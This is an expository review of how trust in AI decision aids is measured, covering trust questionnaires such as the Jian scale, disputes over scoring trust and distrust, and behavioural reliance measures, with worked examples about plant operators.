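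Surveys can ask about a particular decision by describing it in a scenario. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at BI Norwegian Business School, Salvesen and Møller (2022) gave 192 people written scenarios about using an AI decision aid. People who perceived more of certain kinds of situational risk were less inclined to rely on the aid. This fits Mayer and colleagues' idea that trust has to exceed the perceived risk. The thesis found no support for its other main hypothesis, that certain risks would stand out more to people with a "fixed" digital mindset, roughly the belief that ability with technology cannot change. Because the scenarios were hypothetical, respondents did not face the consequences of relying on the aid.

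Perceived risk may also matter less than acceptance models suggest. In Gu and Zhang's survey, it had an indirect negative link with acceptance through trust, but its overall correlation with acceptance was close to zero (0.05), so people who saw more risk in medical AI were generally no less willing to accept it. Those who had already used medical AI perceived very slightly more risk than those who hadn't (d = 0.15), perhaps because they had learned about its dangers by using it.

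### Trust in the people around the system

Questionnaires can only measure the kinds of trust that researchers think to ask about. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who develop or manage AI systems and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly about job applications. Both groups put great weight on trust in other people, and the researchers concluded that it seemed to matter more than the system's technical features.

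According to one research manager, users who trust the development team may trust a system before it exists, especially if they helped to design it. A product chief said users are reassured when thousands of others have found the system's feedback useful, and more so when an expert in the field confirms what the AI recommends. A job applicant said that trust in the system went together with trust in the people using it, and that these people should at least tell applicants about the system. Several interviewees valued certification only if they trusted the organisation behind it.

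The interviewees also doubted that behaviour reveals trust. The head of a company that makes AI for evaluating law cases said that users might follow its recommendations because they "have no other solutions". Some developers thought that explaining a recommendation would help people judge its quality, but one job applicant objected that anyone with time to study the explanations would have made the decision without the AI. That objection is stronger for an operator who has ten minutes to decide.

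These accounts cannot show how common such views are. The researchers found participants partly through friends and colleagues, and interviewed no one who makes decisions with an AI aid. The developers described users' trust second-hand, and they have a commercial reason to believe that good relations with clients build it. Unlike the plant operator, the job applicants could not accept or reject the AI's advice, but they were affected by how someone else used it.

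Musau's finding that trust in management made almost no direct difference need not conflict with the interviews, because the two concern different people. Musau asked about top managers, and an employee may consider them honest and competent without thinking they know anything about AI. The interviewees talked mainly about the people who build, use or certify AI. Musau's result for social influence, which excluded pressure from the organisation's leaders, is closer to what the interviewees described.

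A survey could test the interviewees' claim by asking operators separately about their trust in the aid, its vendor, their colleagues and their managers. A better test would arise if the vendor were found to have concealed faults in an unrelated product while the aid kept performing as well as before at the plant. If operators then checked the aid's diagnoses more often, this would show that they had been relying partly on the vendor's honesty, which a question about the aid's accuracy would not have revealed.

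## The dispute over trust questionnaires

To study whether operators' trust affects what they do, researchers have to measure it, and most use questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use them. Much of the evidence described so far therefore depends on what the questionnaires measure, and researchers disagree about that. Different researchers can score the same answer to the same statement as low trust, distrust or perceived risk.

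### Twelve statements from a list of words

The most popular published trust questionnaire is the 12-item scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). Researchers call it the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, the Trust in Automated Systems Survey or the Trust in Automation Scale, so studies that seem to use different questionnaires may have used the same one. People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five statements express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded way, it will cause harm, the person is suspicious of it, and the person is wary of it. The other seven express trust: the person is confident in the system, can trust it and is familiar with it, and the system is dependable, is reliable, has integrity and provides security.

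*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes a questionnaire built from people's ratings of words, whereas earlier questionnaires started from theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust in writing and judged 138 candidate words, which the researchers had collected from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. That left 96 words. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. The researchers kept 30 of the most strongly related words, and 30 more students rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. The researchers then grouped the words by cluster analysis and wrote one statement for each group. For example, the statement that the system is reliable represents a group that also included honesty, friendship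 and love.

None of these students rated an actual system. Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making a system perform worse and checking whether people's ratings and reliance fall together. Reviewers for a scale database at George Mason University later found that the 2000 paper met only 6 of their 13 criteria. They found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity, and could not tell whether anyone had tried out the statements, as opposed to the words, before publication. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. An average slightly above the midpoint is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

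### One line or two attitudes

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. For automated systems, a word's average rating for trust correlated at −0.95 with its average rating for distrust, so they saw no need to measure the two separately.

But that correlation compares words rather than people, so it shows only that words like "honesty" and "deception" have opposite meanings. Someone might still feel trust and distrust at the same time, just as many people feel both affection and resentment towards the same relative. The experiment couldn't have detected such a mixture, because some students rated the words for trust and others rated them for distrust.

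If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, an operator who comes to trust her aid more must distrust it less, but if they are separate attitudes, she may have a lot of both or little of either. Scharowski and colleagues point out that someone new to a system has no basis for either, and that a low trust score alone can't distinguish a newcomer from someone who has learned to distrust the system. A manager would want to treat these two people differently, because the newcomer needs experience with the aid, while the other operator may know about a fault that someone should fix.

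Their example of high trust combined with high distrust is less convincing. In it, a person both trusts and distrusts a chatbot because she has seen it write good poems and give inaccurate references to scientific papers. It would be simpler to say that she trusts it for poems but not for references, which one question about each task would capture without a second dimension. The same applies to the operator whose aid is good at diagnosing blocked lines but poor at diagnosing drifting sensors. A better case for two attitudes would be an operator who thinks the aid is very accurate at a particular task but suspects that the vendor has tuned it to protect the company from lawsuits. Even then, the two attitudes might be her judgements of ability and benevolence, which Mayer and colleagues had already separated.

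### Two validations and two ways of scoring

Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale with 1,485 US adults, who each watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one AI system behaving well and the other badly. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The good chatbot answered easy questions correctly, while the bad one made mistakes such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in the scale, reworded to refer to "the AI" instead of "the system".

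Their answers clearly distinguished good AI from bad. Average trust was higher for the good chatbot than for the bad one (4.57 versus 2.00) and higher for the good car than for the bad one (4.10 versus 2.06). Average distrust was higher for the bad chatbot (4.81 versus 2.31) and the bad car (4.95 versus 2.90).

The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed grouping of the items accounts for the correlations among people's answers. In a one-factor model, a single attitude shapes the answers to all 12 items. In a two-factor model, one attitude shapes the answers to the seven trust items and another shapes the answers to the five distrust items, though the two attitudes may be correlated.

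| Index of fit | One factor | Two factors | Usual target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.157 | 0.103 | below 0.06 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.085 | 0.051 | 0.08 or below |
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.95 or above |

*Results from Scharowski and colleagues.*

Two factors fit much better than one, but the RMSEA is still well above its target, so the two-factor model doesn't fully explain the answers either. One weak item is familiarity, which had a loading of only 0.49, compared with about 0.95 for confidence, dependability, reliability and trust. A loading shows how closely an item follows its factor, on a scale that normally runs up to 1. The low loading is unsurprising, since an operator can know an aid well and still distrust it.

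Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, well short of −0.95. Even −0.70 exaggerates how opposed they were in any one situation, because half the responses concerned a good AI and half a bad one, and that difference alone pushes trust and distrust in opposite directions. A calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a correlation of about −0.45 among people who watched the same video. At that correlation, trust in the car would explain only about a fifth of the variation in distrust.

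This favours two scores, although the videos were poorly suited to producing trust and distrust together because each AI was either consistently good or consistently bad. A chatbot that got some kinds of question right and others badly wrong would have been a better test.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath et al., 2025) tested the same scale with written descriptions of AI systems. In each of the first two studies, 270 US adults read about one of three AI applications, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that helps people choose a phone plan. The descriptions varied the AI's performance in one study and its integrity in the other. Trust scores were much higher for the better systems (d = 1.5 to 2.5).

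The two teams agree about most of the facts but disagree about how to score the questionnaire. Both found that the ratings respond strongly to how trustworthy an AI seems, across several applications, and that the items form two groups, five about distrust and seven about trust. The item about being wary was associated with both groups in McGrath and colleagues' first study, but fitted better with the distrust items in their second. Scharowski and colleagues advise researchers to average the trust items and the distrust items separately and never to combine them. McGrath and colleagues reverse the scores on the distrust items and average all 12.

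McGrath and colleagues justify the single score partly by the scale's internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as the items on a scale correlate more strongly, was 0.94 in both studies. But alpha can be high even when a scale measures two different things. If the seven trust items correlated at 0.7 with one another, the five distrust items correlated at 0.6, and the two sets were uncorrelated, alpha for all 12 items would still be about 0.85, which researchers generally consider good. McGrath and colleagues also compared only two versions of the two-factor model, so they did not test whether one factor would be enough.

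They suggest, more plausibly, that both factors may reflect one broader attitude of trust. Factor analysis of these 12 items cannot show whether this is true, because with only two factors, a model with a broader attitude behind them fits exactly as well as a model in which the factors are merely correlated.

### Whether the wording created the second factor

Every distrust item on the scale is negative about the system, and every trust item is positive. The second factor may therefore reflect how people respond to negative statements rather than distrust. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others don't notice when the items switch between negative and positive. Questionnaires about usability and website design have produced spurious factors in this way. Both teams acknowledge that it could have happened here.

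Scharowski and colleagues reply that theory gives independent reasons to separate trust from distrust, and that the two relate differently to people's feelings. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust and −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. They argue that these correlations should differ only in sign if distrust were simply the reverse of trust.

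But a habit of choosing high numbers could produce the same pattern. The questions about feelings also used a scale that ran up to "extremely", so the habit would push all four correlations upwards. If the true correlations of positive feelings with trust and distrust were 0.29 and −0.29, an upward shift of 0.12 would give the 0.41 and −0.17 that the researchers found. For negative feelings, a shift of 0.07 from −0.39 and 0.39 would give the observed −0.32 and 0.46. The habit's actual effect is unlikely to be so neat, but the evidence from feelings does not rule out this explanation.

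A researcher could separate the effects of wording and content by adding a negatively worded item about reliability, such as "The system is unreliable", and a positively worded item about honesty, such as "The system is honest with me". If answers to "unreliable" group with answers to the other reliability items, content matters more. If they group with answers to "deceptive" and "underhanded", the wording is probably responsible. Researchers could also test whether distrust predicts anything that trust does not. For example, among operators with equal trust scores, those with higher distrust scores might check the aid's diagnoses more often. A mere habit of choosing high numbers would probably not explain that difference.

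### What a single score hides

Suppose three operators fill in the scale after using the same aid for a month. One answers 6 to every item, another 4, and the third 2. To get a single score, a researcher reverses the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, then averages all 12 items. The first operator's score is (7 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 4.33.

| Answer to every item | Trust score | Distrust score | Single score |
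|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.67 |

The three operators' single scores differ by at most two-thirds of a point, and a researcher would probably describe all three as neutral, but their separate trust and distrust scores differ by up to four points. The first operator may value the aid and watch it closely, while the third may barely have formed an opinion. A fourth operator, who answers 4 to every trust item and averages 3.2 on the distrust items, would also get a single score of 4.33, although she has little in common with the first.

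The scores in the table also rise slightly with agreement, because there are seven trust items and only five distrust items. An operator who agrees with every item therefore appears to trust the aid slightly more than one who disagrees with every item.

Separate scores for trust and distrust do not show why someone answered 6 throughout. She may have mixed feelings, or may have clicked down the column to get back to work. People who really combine high trust with high distrust may be uncommon. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, sorted 1,426 people in China and the United States by their answers to a new scale that includes four of Jian and colleagues' distrust items. Only 3.7 per cent, about 50 people, combined high trust with high scores on the factor containing those items, and some of them may have answered carelessly. Another 54 per cent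 combined high trust with low scores on that factor.

Reporting both scores is still the better practice, even for researchers who believe trust and distrust form a single dimension, because readers can't recover the two scores from the combined one. If they have the average trust score T and the average distrust score D, they can calculate the combined score as (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12.

### One question or twelve

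Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found that researchers use their own questions even more often than the Jian scale, typically a single question about how much the person trusts the system. They do this partly for convenience, but also because long questionnaires interrupt the task. The drivers in *How Can I Trust You?* could answer one question eight times per drive, but giving 12 ratings each time would have distracted them from the road, and asking only at the end would have relied on their memory. Kohn and colleagues also describe a method in which people report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

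A score from a single question contains more random error than an average of several. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is not random error. If one question has a reliability of 0.6, three comparable questions together have a reliability of about 0.82 and twelve have about 0.95. If the true correlation between trust and a perfectly measured behaviour were 0.5, the observed correlation would average 0.39 with one question, 0.45 with three and 0.49 with twelve, so most of the gain comes from the first two extra questions.

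Single questions are better suited to following one person over time than to comparing people. One operator may take "trust" to mean that the aid is usually right, while another may take it to mean that she would stake her job on the aid. They could give different ratings while holding the same opinion of the aid, and repeating the question wouldn't remove that difference. But if each operator keeps using the word in the same way, a fall from 6 to 4 still shows that her trust has dropped. Repeated single ratings may therefore test Lee and See's feedback loop better than one long questionnaire at the end.

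McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise, a short form with the three items on confidence, reliability and trust. In two further studies with 362 people, it distinguished good AI from bad and predicted the intention to use an AI assistant about as well as the full scale did. The prediction is less impressive because the researchers had chosen the items partly for their correlation with intention. The three items are also close to being one question, since their alpha of 0.97 implies that they correlated with one another at about 0.92. Half of the participants in these studies had read about a good AI and half about a bad one, which probably made the correlations higher than they would be in a control room where everyone uses the same aid.

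The short form contains only trust items, so it measures something different from the 12-item average. The operator who answers 6 to everything scores 4.33 on the full scale and 6 on the short form. The one who answers 2 to everything scores 3.67 on the full scale and 2 on the short form. A plant that used the full scale before a trial and the short form during it could record a large change in trust even if nobody's trust had changed.

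### Trust in systems and trust in health advice

A general scale lets researchers compare trust in a diagnostic aid with trust in an autopilot, but some of its items suit neither very well. A patient reading AI advice about a rash may not know what it would mean for the system to be "underhanded". Kopka and colleagues therefore wrote a scale for AI-generated health advice. They used generative AI to develop the items and asked 10 experts and 30 lay people to assess them. The final 10-item version measures trust and distrust separately, each with a part about beliefs and a part about feelings.

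The new scale's trust and distrust scores correlated at 0.67 and −0.66 with the Jian scale. The two instruments overlap but are not interchangeable, since either one predicts only about 45 per cent of the variation in the other. The rest could reflect something about health advice that a general scale misses, or a difference between trusting a piece of advice and trusting the system that produced it. Trust on the new scale also correlated with reliance (0.37), but to justify a specialised scale, a researcher would need to show that it predicts reliance better than a general one does for the same people.

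A four-item version of the scale correlated at 0.96 with the full version. Part of that correlation is automatic, because the full version includes the same four items and any random error in them.

Special scales make results harder to combine. *Measuring trust* analyzes the text of 46 trust questionnaires, with 626 items in total, from research on automation, e-commerce and relationships between people. If each hospital department had its own scale, nobody could tell whether radiologists trusted their aids more than pharmacists trusted theirs. A practical solution is to ask a few general items everywhere and add specific ones where needed.

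### When perceived risk is part of the trust score

Most of the models treat perceived risk as separate from trust. Sun and colleagues designed a scale for generative AI that makes it one of four components of trust, alongside affective trust, competence trust, and benevolence and integrity. They started with 72 items from older scales and interviews, and reduced these to 22 after surveying 1,546 people.

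The perceived-risk component has five items. Four are distrust items from the Jian scale, about deception, underhandedness, suspicion and harm, and the fifth is the statement that interacting with AI is risky. Sun and colleagues themselves write that this component reflects distrust. Strong agreement that the AI is deceptive therefore counts as distrust for Scharowski and colleagues, low trust for McGrath and colleagues, and high perceived risk for Sun and colleagues.

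Mayer and colleagues would not have counted these items as perceived risk, because their definition excluded anything to do with the party being trusted. The items are closer to relational risk, and they leave out situational risk. An operator could consider her aid entirely honest and harmless and still know that the reactor might rupture.

The overlap matters most when a researcher studies how trust and perceived risk are related. Suppose the researcher measures trust with the 12-item average and perceived risk with Sun and colleagues' five items, both on a 7-point scale. An operator then reads that the vendor has misled other customers, and her answers to the four shared items rise from 2 to 5 while her other answers stay the same. Her trust score falls by 1 point and her perceived-risk score rises by 2.4 points. Because both scores include the same four answers, the researcher could mistake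 these changes for evidence that trust and perceived risk affect each other.

The same thing happens across a whole sample. With the invented correlations used earlier (0.7 among the trust items, 0.6 among the negative items, now including the one about risk, and zero between the two sets), the 12-item trust score and the perceived-risk score would correlate at about −0.55. If the researcher measured trust with only the seven positive items, the correlation would be zero.

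Removing duplicate items does not fully solve the problem. One item on the Jian scale is about whether the system's actions will have a harmful outcome, which depends on the plant as well as the aid. If engineers install a relief valve, an operator may expect less harm from a wrong diagnosis and rate that item lower. Her overall trust score would rise even though her opinion of the aid had not changed. A researcher testing Mayer and colleagues' idea that trust must exceed perceived risk would then be comparing perceived risk with a trust score that partly measures the same risk.

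Answers to questions about risk can also reflect opinions of the aid. Kohn and colleagues treat perceived risk as a feature of the situation that doesn't depend on how trustworthy the system seems. But when Scharowski and colleagues asked how risky the scenario in each video was, from 0 to 100, the average rating was 39 for the good car and 89 for the bad one, and 8 for the good chatbot and 46 for the bad one. The AI's behaviour affected the ratings more than whether it was a car or a chatbot. A question about situational risk should therefore ask how much harm a wrong decision would do, without mentioning the aid.

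### What to report with a trust score

Intentions can get into a trust score in the same way as risk. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of how people look for health information, adapted 11 items from a scale about legal advice. The score combines beliefs about AI assistants with intentions to rely on them, share information with them and follow their advice. The researchers state this openly, and a broad score is reasonable for some purposes. But it could not show that trust leads to an intention to rely, because it already includes that intention.

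Readers can spot such problems only if researchers print the exact statements and say which ones they averaged or reversed, because the name of a scale doesn't show whether its items were changed. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the items of the questionnaires they use. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers have used the Jian scale, warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated measure. Researchers should also report the average, spread and internal consistency of the trust and distrust items separately, and state which definition of trust they had in mind.

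The meaning of a trust rating also depends on whether people gave it before they used the aid, after a failure, or after learning how their decisions had turned out. Readers need to know whether the questions concerned the whole system or one function. Because the Jian scale tends to produce positive ratings, readers also need scores on the same items from another group or an earlier survey for comparison.

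A single trust score can hide operators' distrust of an aid. If a plant reports only that trust averages 4.33 out of 7, its managers might conclude that the operators are indifferent. The same answers could be reported as averages of 5.0 for trust and 4.6 for distrust, measured three months after installation and a week after a false diagnosis. Managers who saw that report would know to ask what the operators had become wary of.

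## Measuring reliance from behaviour

Researchers can also record what people do with an aid's advice. A control room's log may show which recommendations an operator accepted, how quickly, and whether she had someone check a gauge first. Some researchers treat such records as a measure of trust, but others argue that they show only reliance, which has many causes besides trust.

### Whether following an aid shows trust

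*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Lai and Tan measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's recommendations. Raees and Papangelis call this "demonstrated" trust, as opposed to the "perceived" trust that people report.

The best argument for this approach is that relying on an aid makes the operator vulnerable, and both standard definitions of trust include vulnerability. An operator who delegates a decision she could make herself is exposed to the aid's mistakes, whereas rating her trust on a questionnaire carries no such risk. Kohn and colleagues therefore regard delegation as a strong sign of trust. They also describe an economic game based on the same principle, in which a participant receives money and can send some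 of it to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may be tripled. Researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust. A practical advantage of measuring behaviour is that researchers can record it at every decision without interrupting the work.

However, people also follow advice they distrust, so a log of their decisions is not enough to tell whether they trusted it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still thinks the adviser's recommendation is the best option. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) mentions a judge who distrusts a tool but bases a sentence on it to pass on responsibility.

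Defining trust as following advice also makes "trust causes reliance" true by definition, so no experiment could test it. Dekker and Hollnagel found the same circularity in explanations of accidents.

Kohn and colleagues class these behaviours as "risk-taking in the relationship", which Mayer and colleagues' model separates from trust itself, but still list them as trust measures because trust helps to produce them. It is clearer to call them measures of reliance. They can be evidence of trust when an experimenter has held their other causes steady, as in the proposed experiment in which only some doctors hear the aid praised.

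### Agreement, switching and the weight of advice

The most common behavioural measure is the agreement percentage, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the aid's. It appears in 29 of the 71 studies of reliance on AI that Eckhardt and colleagues surveyed. The measure is weak because people often agree with an aid without relying on it. In the earlier illustration, the operator and the aid disagreed in 26 cases out of 100, so they would agree in the other 74 even if she never looked at its screen. Her agreement will also rise if she becomes more skilled or the cases become easier.

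A person's own answer may match the aid's by coincidence, so some researchers record an answer before showing the advice. They then calculate the switch percentage, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer. People who are sure of their first answer will switch less, whatever they think of the aid, and people may also switch because a second look at the case changed their minds.

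When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an operator estimates that the reactor will reach its pressure limit in 20 minutes, the aid predicts 10, and she revises her estimate to 14. The weight is (14 − 20) / (10 − 20) = 0.6, so she moved 60 per cent of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

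A higher weight is not always better. If she and the aid are equally accurate and err independently, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either one, so the best weight is 0.5. The measure is also unstable when the two estimates start close together. If she first says 11, the aid says 10 and she ends at 9, the weight is 2, although she moved by only two minutes. If they start with the same number, the weight is undefined.

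### Alarms, checks and reaction times

Researchers studying alarms measure compliance with warnings separately from reliance in Meyer's narrow sense, which means not intervening while the alarm is silent. Combining the two can be very misleading. In the earlier example of an alarm that sounds about 11 times in 1,000 readings, an operator who ignored every alarm and never intervened during the silences would still have done what the alarm indicated about 989 times.

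Compliance depends on trust, but also on plant rules and the consequences of a needless response. An operator who leaves a silent system alone may just be busy. Workload also affects intervention, another common measure, because an operator with little else to do can take over more easily.

Verification seems to be a more direct sign of distrust, and Kohn and colleagues describe it as a relatively objective measure, but it also depends on other things. People check less when checking takes more time or effort, and there is some evidence that they check more when bored. On the virtual ramp, people with a complete diagnosis checked more when the drop was higher, although their trust in the aid was about the same. If a plant moved its pressure gauge next to the operator's desk, she would probably check it much more often, even if her trust hadn't changed.

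Speed is even harder to interpret. Researchers usually take quick acceptance of a recommendation as a sign of trust, and a slow decision as a sign that the person wants to consider the options. But when the automation misses something and the person has to respond, they take a slow response as a sign of too much trust, because the person was not prepared to step in. Difficult cases, tiredness and lack of practice slow people down in both situations. Kohn and colleagues report that the evidence linking trust to response time is mixed.

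Eye trackers show where people look. Researchers usually assume that people who trust automation watch it less, which fits the modest negative correlation in Patton's review and the behaviour of the drivers in the rain. But workload and display position also affect gaze, and people can look at a display without checking whether it is right. An eye tracker on the *Royal Majesty* would have recorded officers reading the ship's position from the receiver every hour, even though the receiver was wrong.

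Some researchers instead measure bodily responses, such as sweating, changes in heart rate or brain activity. Kohn and colleagues link sweating and heart rate to both trust and perceived risk, so these measures are poorly suited to testing how the two are related. An operator's heart may race because she doubts the aid, or because she believes it and expects the vessel to rupture.

### Answering before or after seeing the advice

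Of the studies that Eckhardt and colleagues surveyed, 36 asked people for an answer before showing the advice and 35 did not. Asking first lets researchers distinguish people who were persuaded by the advice from those who already agreed with it, but few workplaces operate that way. For example, an operator with ten minutes to act would not normally enter her own diagnosis before reading the aid's.

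Answering first may also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People who have already worked through a case are better prepared to judge the advice, but they may also stick to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues cite evidence that answering first can reduce over-reliance, but suspect that it made people in their own experiment too reluctant to switch. Spillner and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants accepted more wrong advice when they had chosen first. The effect probably depends on the task, so the percentage of people who switch after answering first may not predict what people would do when they don't answer first.

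Researchers can estimate the missing first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest using data from people who did the same task unaided to model what others would decide without the aid. A simpler method is to give some participants no advice. If their answers match the aid's 70 per cent of the time, and people who see the advice match it 85 per cent of the time, the advice raised agreement by 15 percentage points. This method measures the aid's effect on a group, but it can't show which of one operator's decisions the aid changed.

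### Switching when wrong and holding firm when right

None of the measures so far shows whether reliance was appropriate, because they leave out whether the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios that include this. Both use only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the aid's:

- **Relative AI reliance** is how often a person switches to the aid's answer when she was wrong and the aid was right.
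- **Relative self-reliance** is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and the aid was wrong.

Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100 per cent on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues expect that nobody will achieve this in practice, because some of an aid's errors follow no pattern that a person could learn.

In an experiment that tested the ratios, 200 people recruited online judged whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake. Everyone answered, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it. Relative AI reliance was 30 per cent without the highlighting and 39 per cent with it. Relative self-reliance was 72 per cent without it and 69 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

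Schemmer and colleagues seem too generous in interpreting the 72 per cent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Without highlighting, people kept a right answer 72 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, so they switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time. They switched to right advice 30 per cent of the time, which means they could hardly tell right advice from wrong and mostly stuck with their first answer. With highlighting, they did a little better, switching to wrong advice 31 per cent of the time and to right advice 39 per cent of the time. Anyone reporting these ratios should also compare the two switching rates, because a high score on one ratio may come from a general reluctance, or readiness, to switch.

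The experiment also supports treating trust and reliance as separate. Highlighting increased people's use of correct advice but left their trust unchanged, at about 4.4 out of 7. People who reported more trust did switch more often, but they switched to both correct and incorrect advice.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied 200 people who judged whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Greater trust in the AI's competence predicted more switches from right answers to wrong ones, but did not clearly predict switches from wrong answers to right ones. The simple correlations differed less, at 0.26 for switches to wrong answers and 0.17 for switches to right ones. People who held the AI more responsible for the outcome also switched from right to wrong more often, so passing on responsibility may increase reliance separately from trust. These results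 are counts rather than ratios, so they do not adjust for the fact that people who are often right at first have more chances to switch to a wrong answer.

### Three operators with the same score

Suppose three operators each diagnose the same 100 faults, choosing between two possible causes for each fault. Each operator gives a first answer, sees the aid's answer, and then gives a final one. All three happen to give the same first answers. The operator and the aid are both right in 60 cases, only the aid is right in 20, only the operator is right in 10, and neither is right in 10. Each operator would therefore get 70 right alone, and the aid gets 80 right. No operator changes her answer when the aid agrees with it.

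Operator A switches to the aid's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where only the aid is right, and keeps her own answer in 4 of the 10 cases where only she is right. Operator B always follows the aid. Operator C switches in 12 of the 20 cases and keeps the original answer in 8 of the 10.

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Final decisions that agree with the aid | 92 | 100 | 84 |
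| Switches, out of 30 disagreements | 22 | 30 | 14 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 0% | 80% |

*An invented example.*

The three operators worked differently, which shows in their agreement with the advice but not in their accuracy. However, in 70 of the cases where each operator agreed with the advice, her answer already matched it before she saw it. Counting switches excludes those 70 cases but still mixes good switches with bad ones. In 6 of her 22 switches, A gave up a right answer.

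The two ratios distinguish good switches from bad ones, but they don't show how many cases each ratio is based on. C's 8 out of 10 looks much better than A's 4 out of 10, but with only ten cases, A's true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Most experiments have even fewer cases per ratio. The hotel-review study had about four for each of a participant's ratios.

Schemmer and colleagues also set a stricter test, in which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the aid do better together than either would alone. All three operators fail it, because the aid alone also gets 80 cases right. Compared with always following the aid, A gains 4 cases by keeping her correct answer when the aid is wrong but loses 4 by rejecting correct advice, while C gains and loses 8 in the same ways.

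The three are equally good only if all errors are equally harmful. Suppose a missed emergency does 100 units of harm and a needless shutdown does 1, and that in all 30 disagreements the aid recommends shutting down. Rejecting good advice then means missing an emergency. A misses 4 emergencies and accepts 6 needless shutdowns, for a total of 406 units of harm. B's errors total only 10 units, and C's total 802. The 10 cases in which neither was right add the same amount of harm for all three.

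If the aid instead recommends carrying on in all 30, the order reverses. A's errors cost 604, B's 1,000 and C's 208, because ruptures now come from accepting bad advice. Real cases would include both kinds of recommendation, so a plant should calculate the ratios separately for each, because the same pair of ratios could describe the safest operator or the most dangerous one.

### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

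Guo and colleagues object to judging each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. They point to a contradiction in earlier research. People who work with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow its advice more. Yet researchers who examine the errors often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

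Their solution is to compare people with a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected result. A person's reliance level, γ, is the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

An operator over-relies on an aid if she relies on it more than a rational decision-maker would, and under-relies if she relies on it less. By this standard, an operator who always follows an aid that is right 95 times in 100 relies on it as much as she should if nothing available to her could reveal its errors.

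The framework then splits a person's lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate the two by calculating the best score anyone could get while accepting the AI's answer as often as that person did.

Suppose the information on the three operators' screens was enough to show, in every disagreement, who was right. A rational decision-maker would take the aid's answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements and get 90 cases right. Operator A took it in 22, so at least 2 of those answers were wrong and she could get at most 88 cases right. She lost 2 cases by relying on the aid too often, and the other 8 by following it in the wrong disagreements.

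| | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aid's answer accepted, out of 30 | 22 | 30 | 14 |
| Best possible score at that rate | 88 | 80 | 84 |
| Actual score | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Discrimination loss | 8 | 0 | 4 |

*Losses are in cases. Guo and colleagues divide them by the most that a person could gain over the better of the two working alone, which is 10 here.*

The operators need different help. A accepts the aid's advice about as often as she should but needs to get better at spotting its errors. C relies on it too little but is good at telling when it is right. She got more correct than the roughly 75 expected of someone who accepted 14 of the 30 answers at random. B accepts everything, so her discrimination loss is zero whether or not she can recognise bad advice.

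These figures depend on how much the operators could have known. If nothing on the screen distinguished good advice from bad, always following the aid would be the best policy, and B would have no loss. Researchers seldom know how much information a case contains. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues probably overestimated what the rational decision-maker could know, but a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

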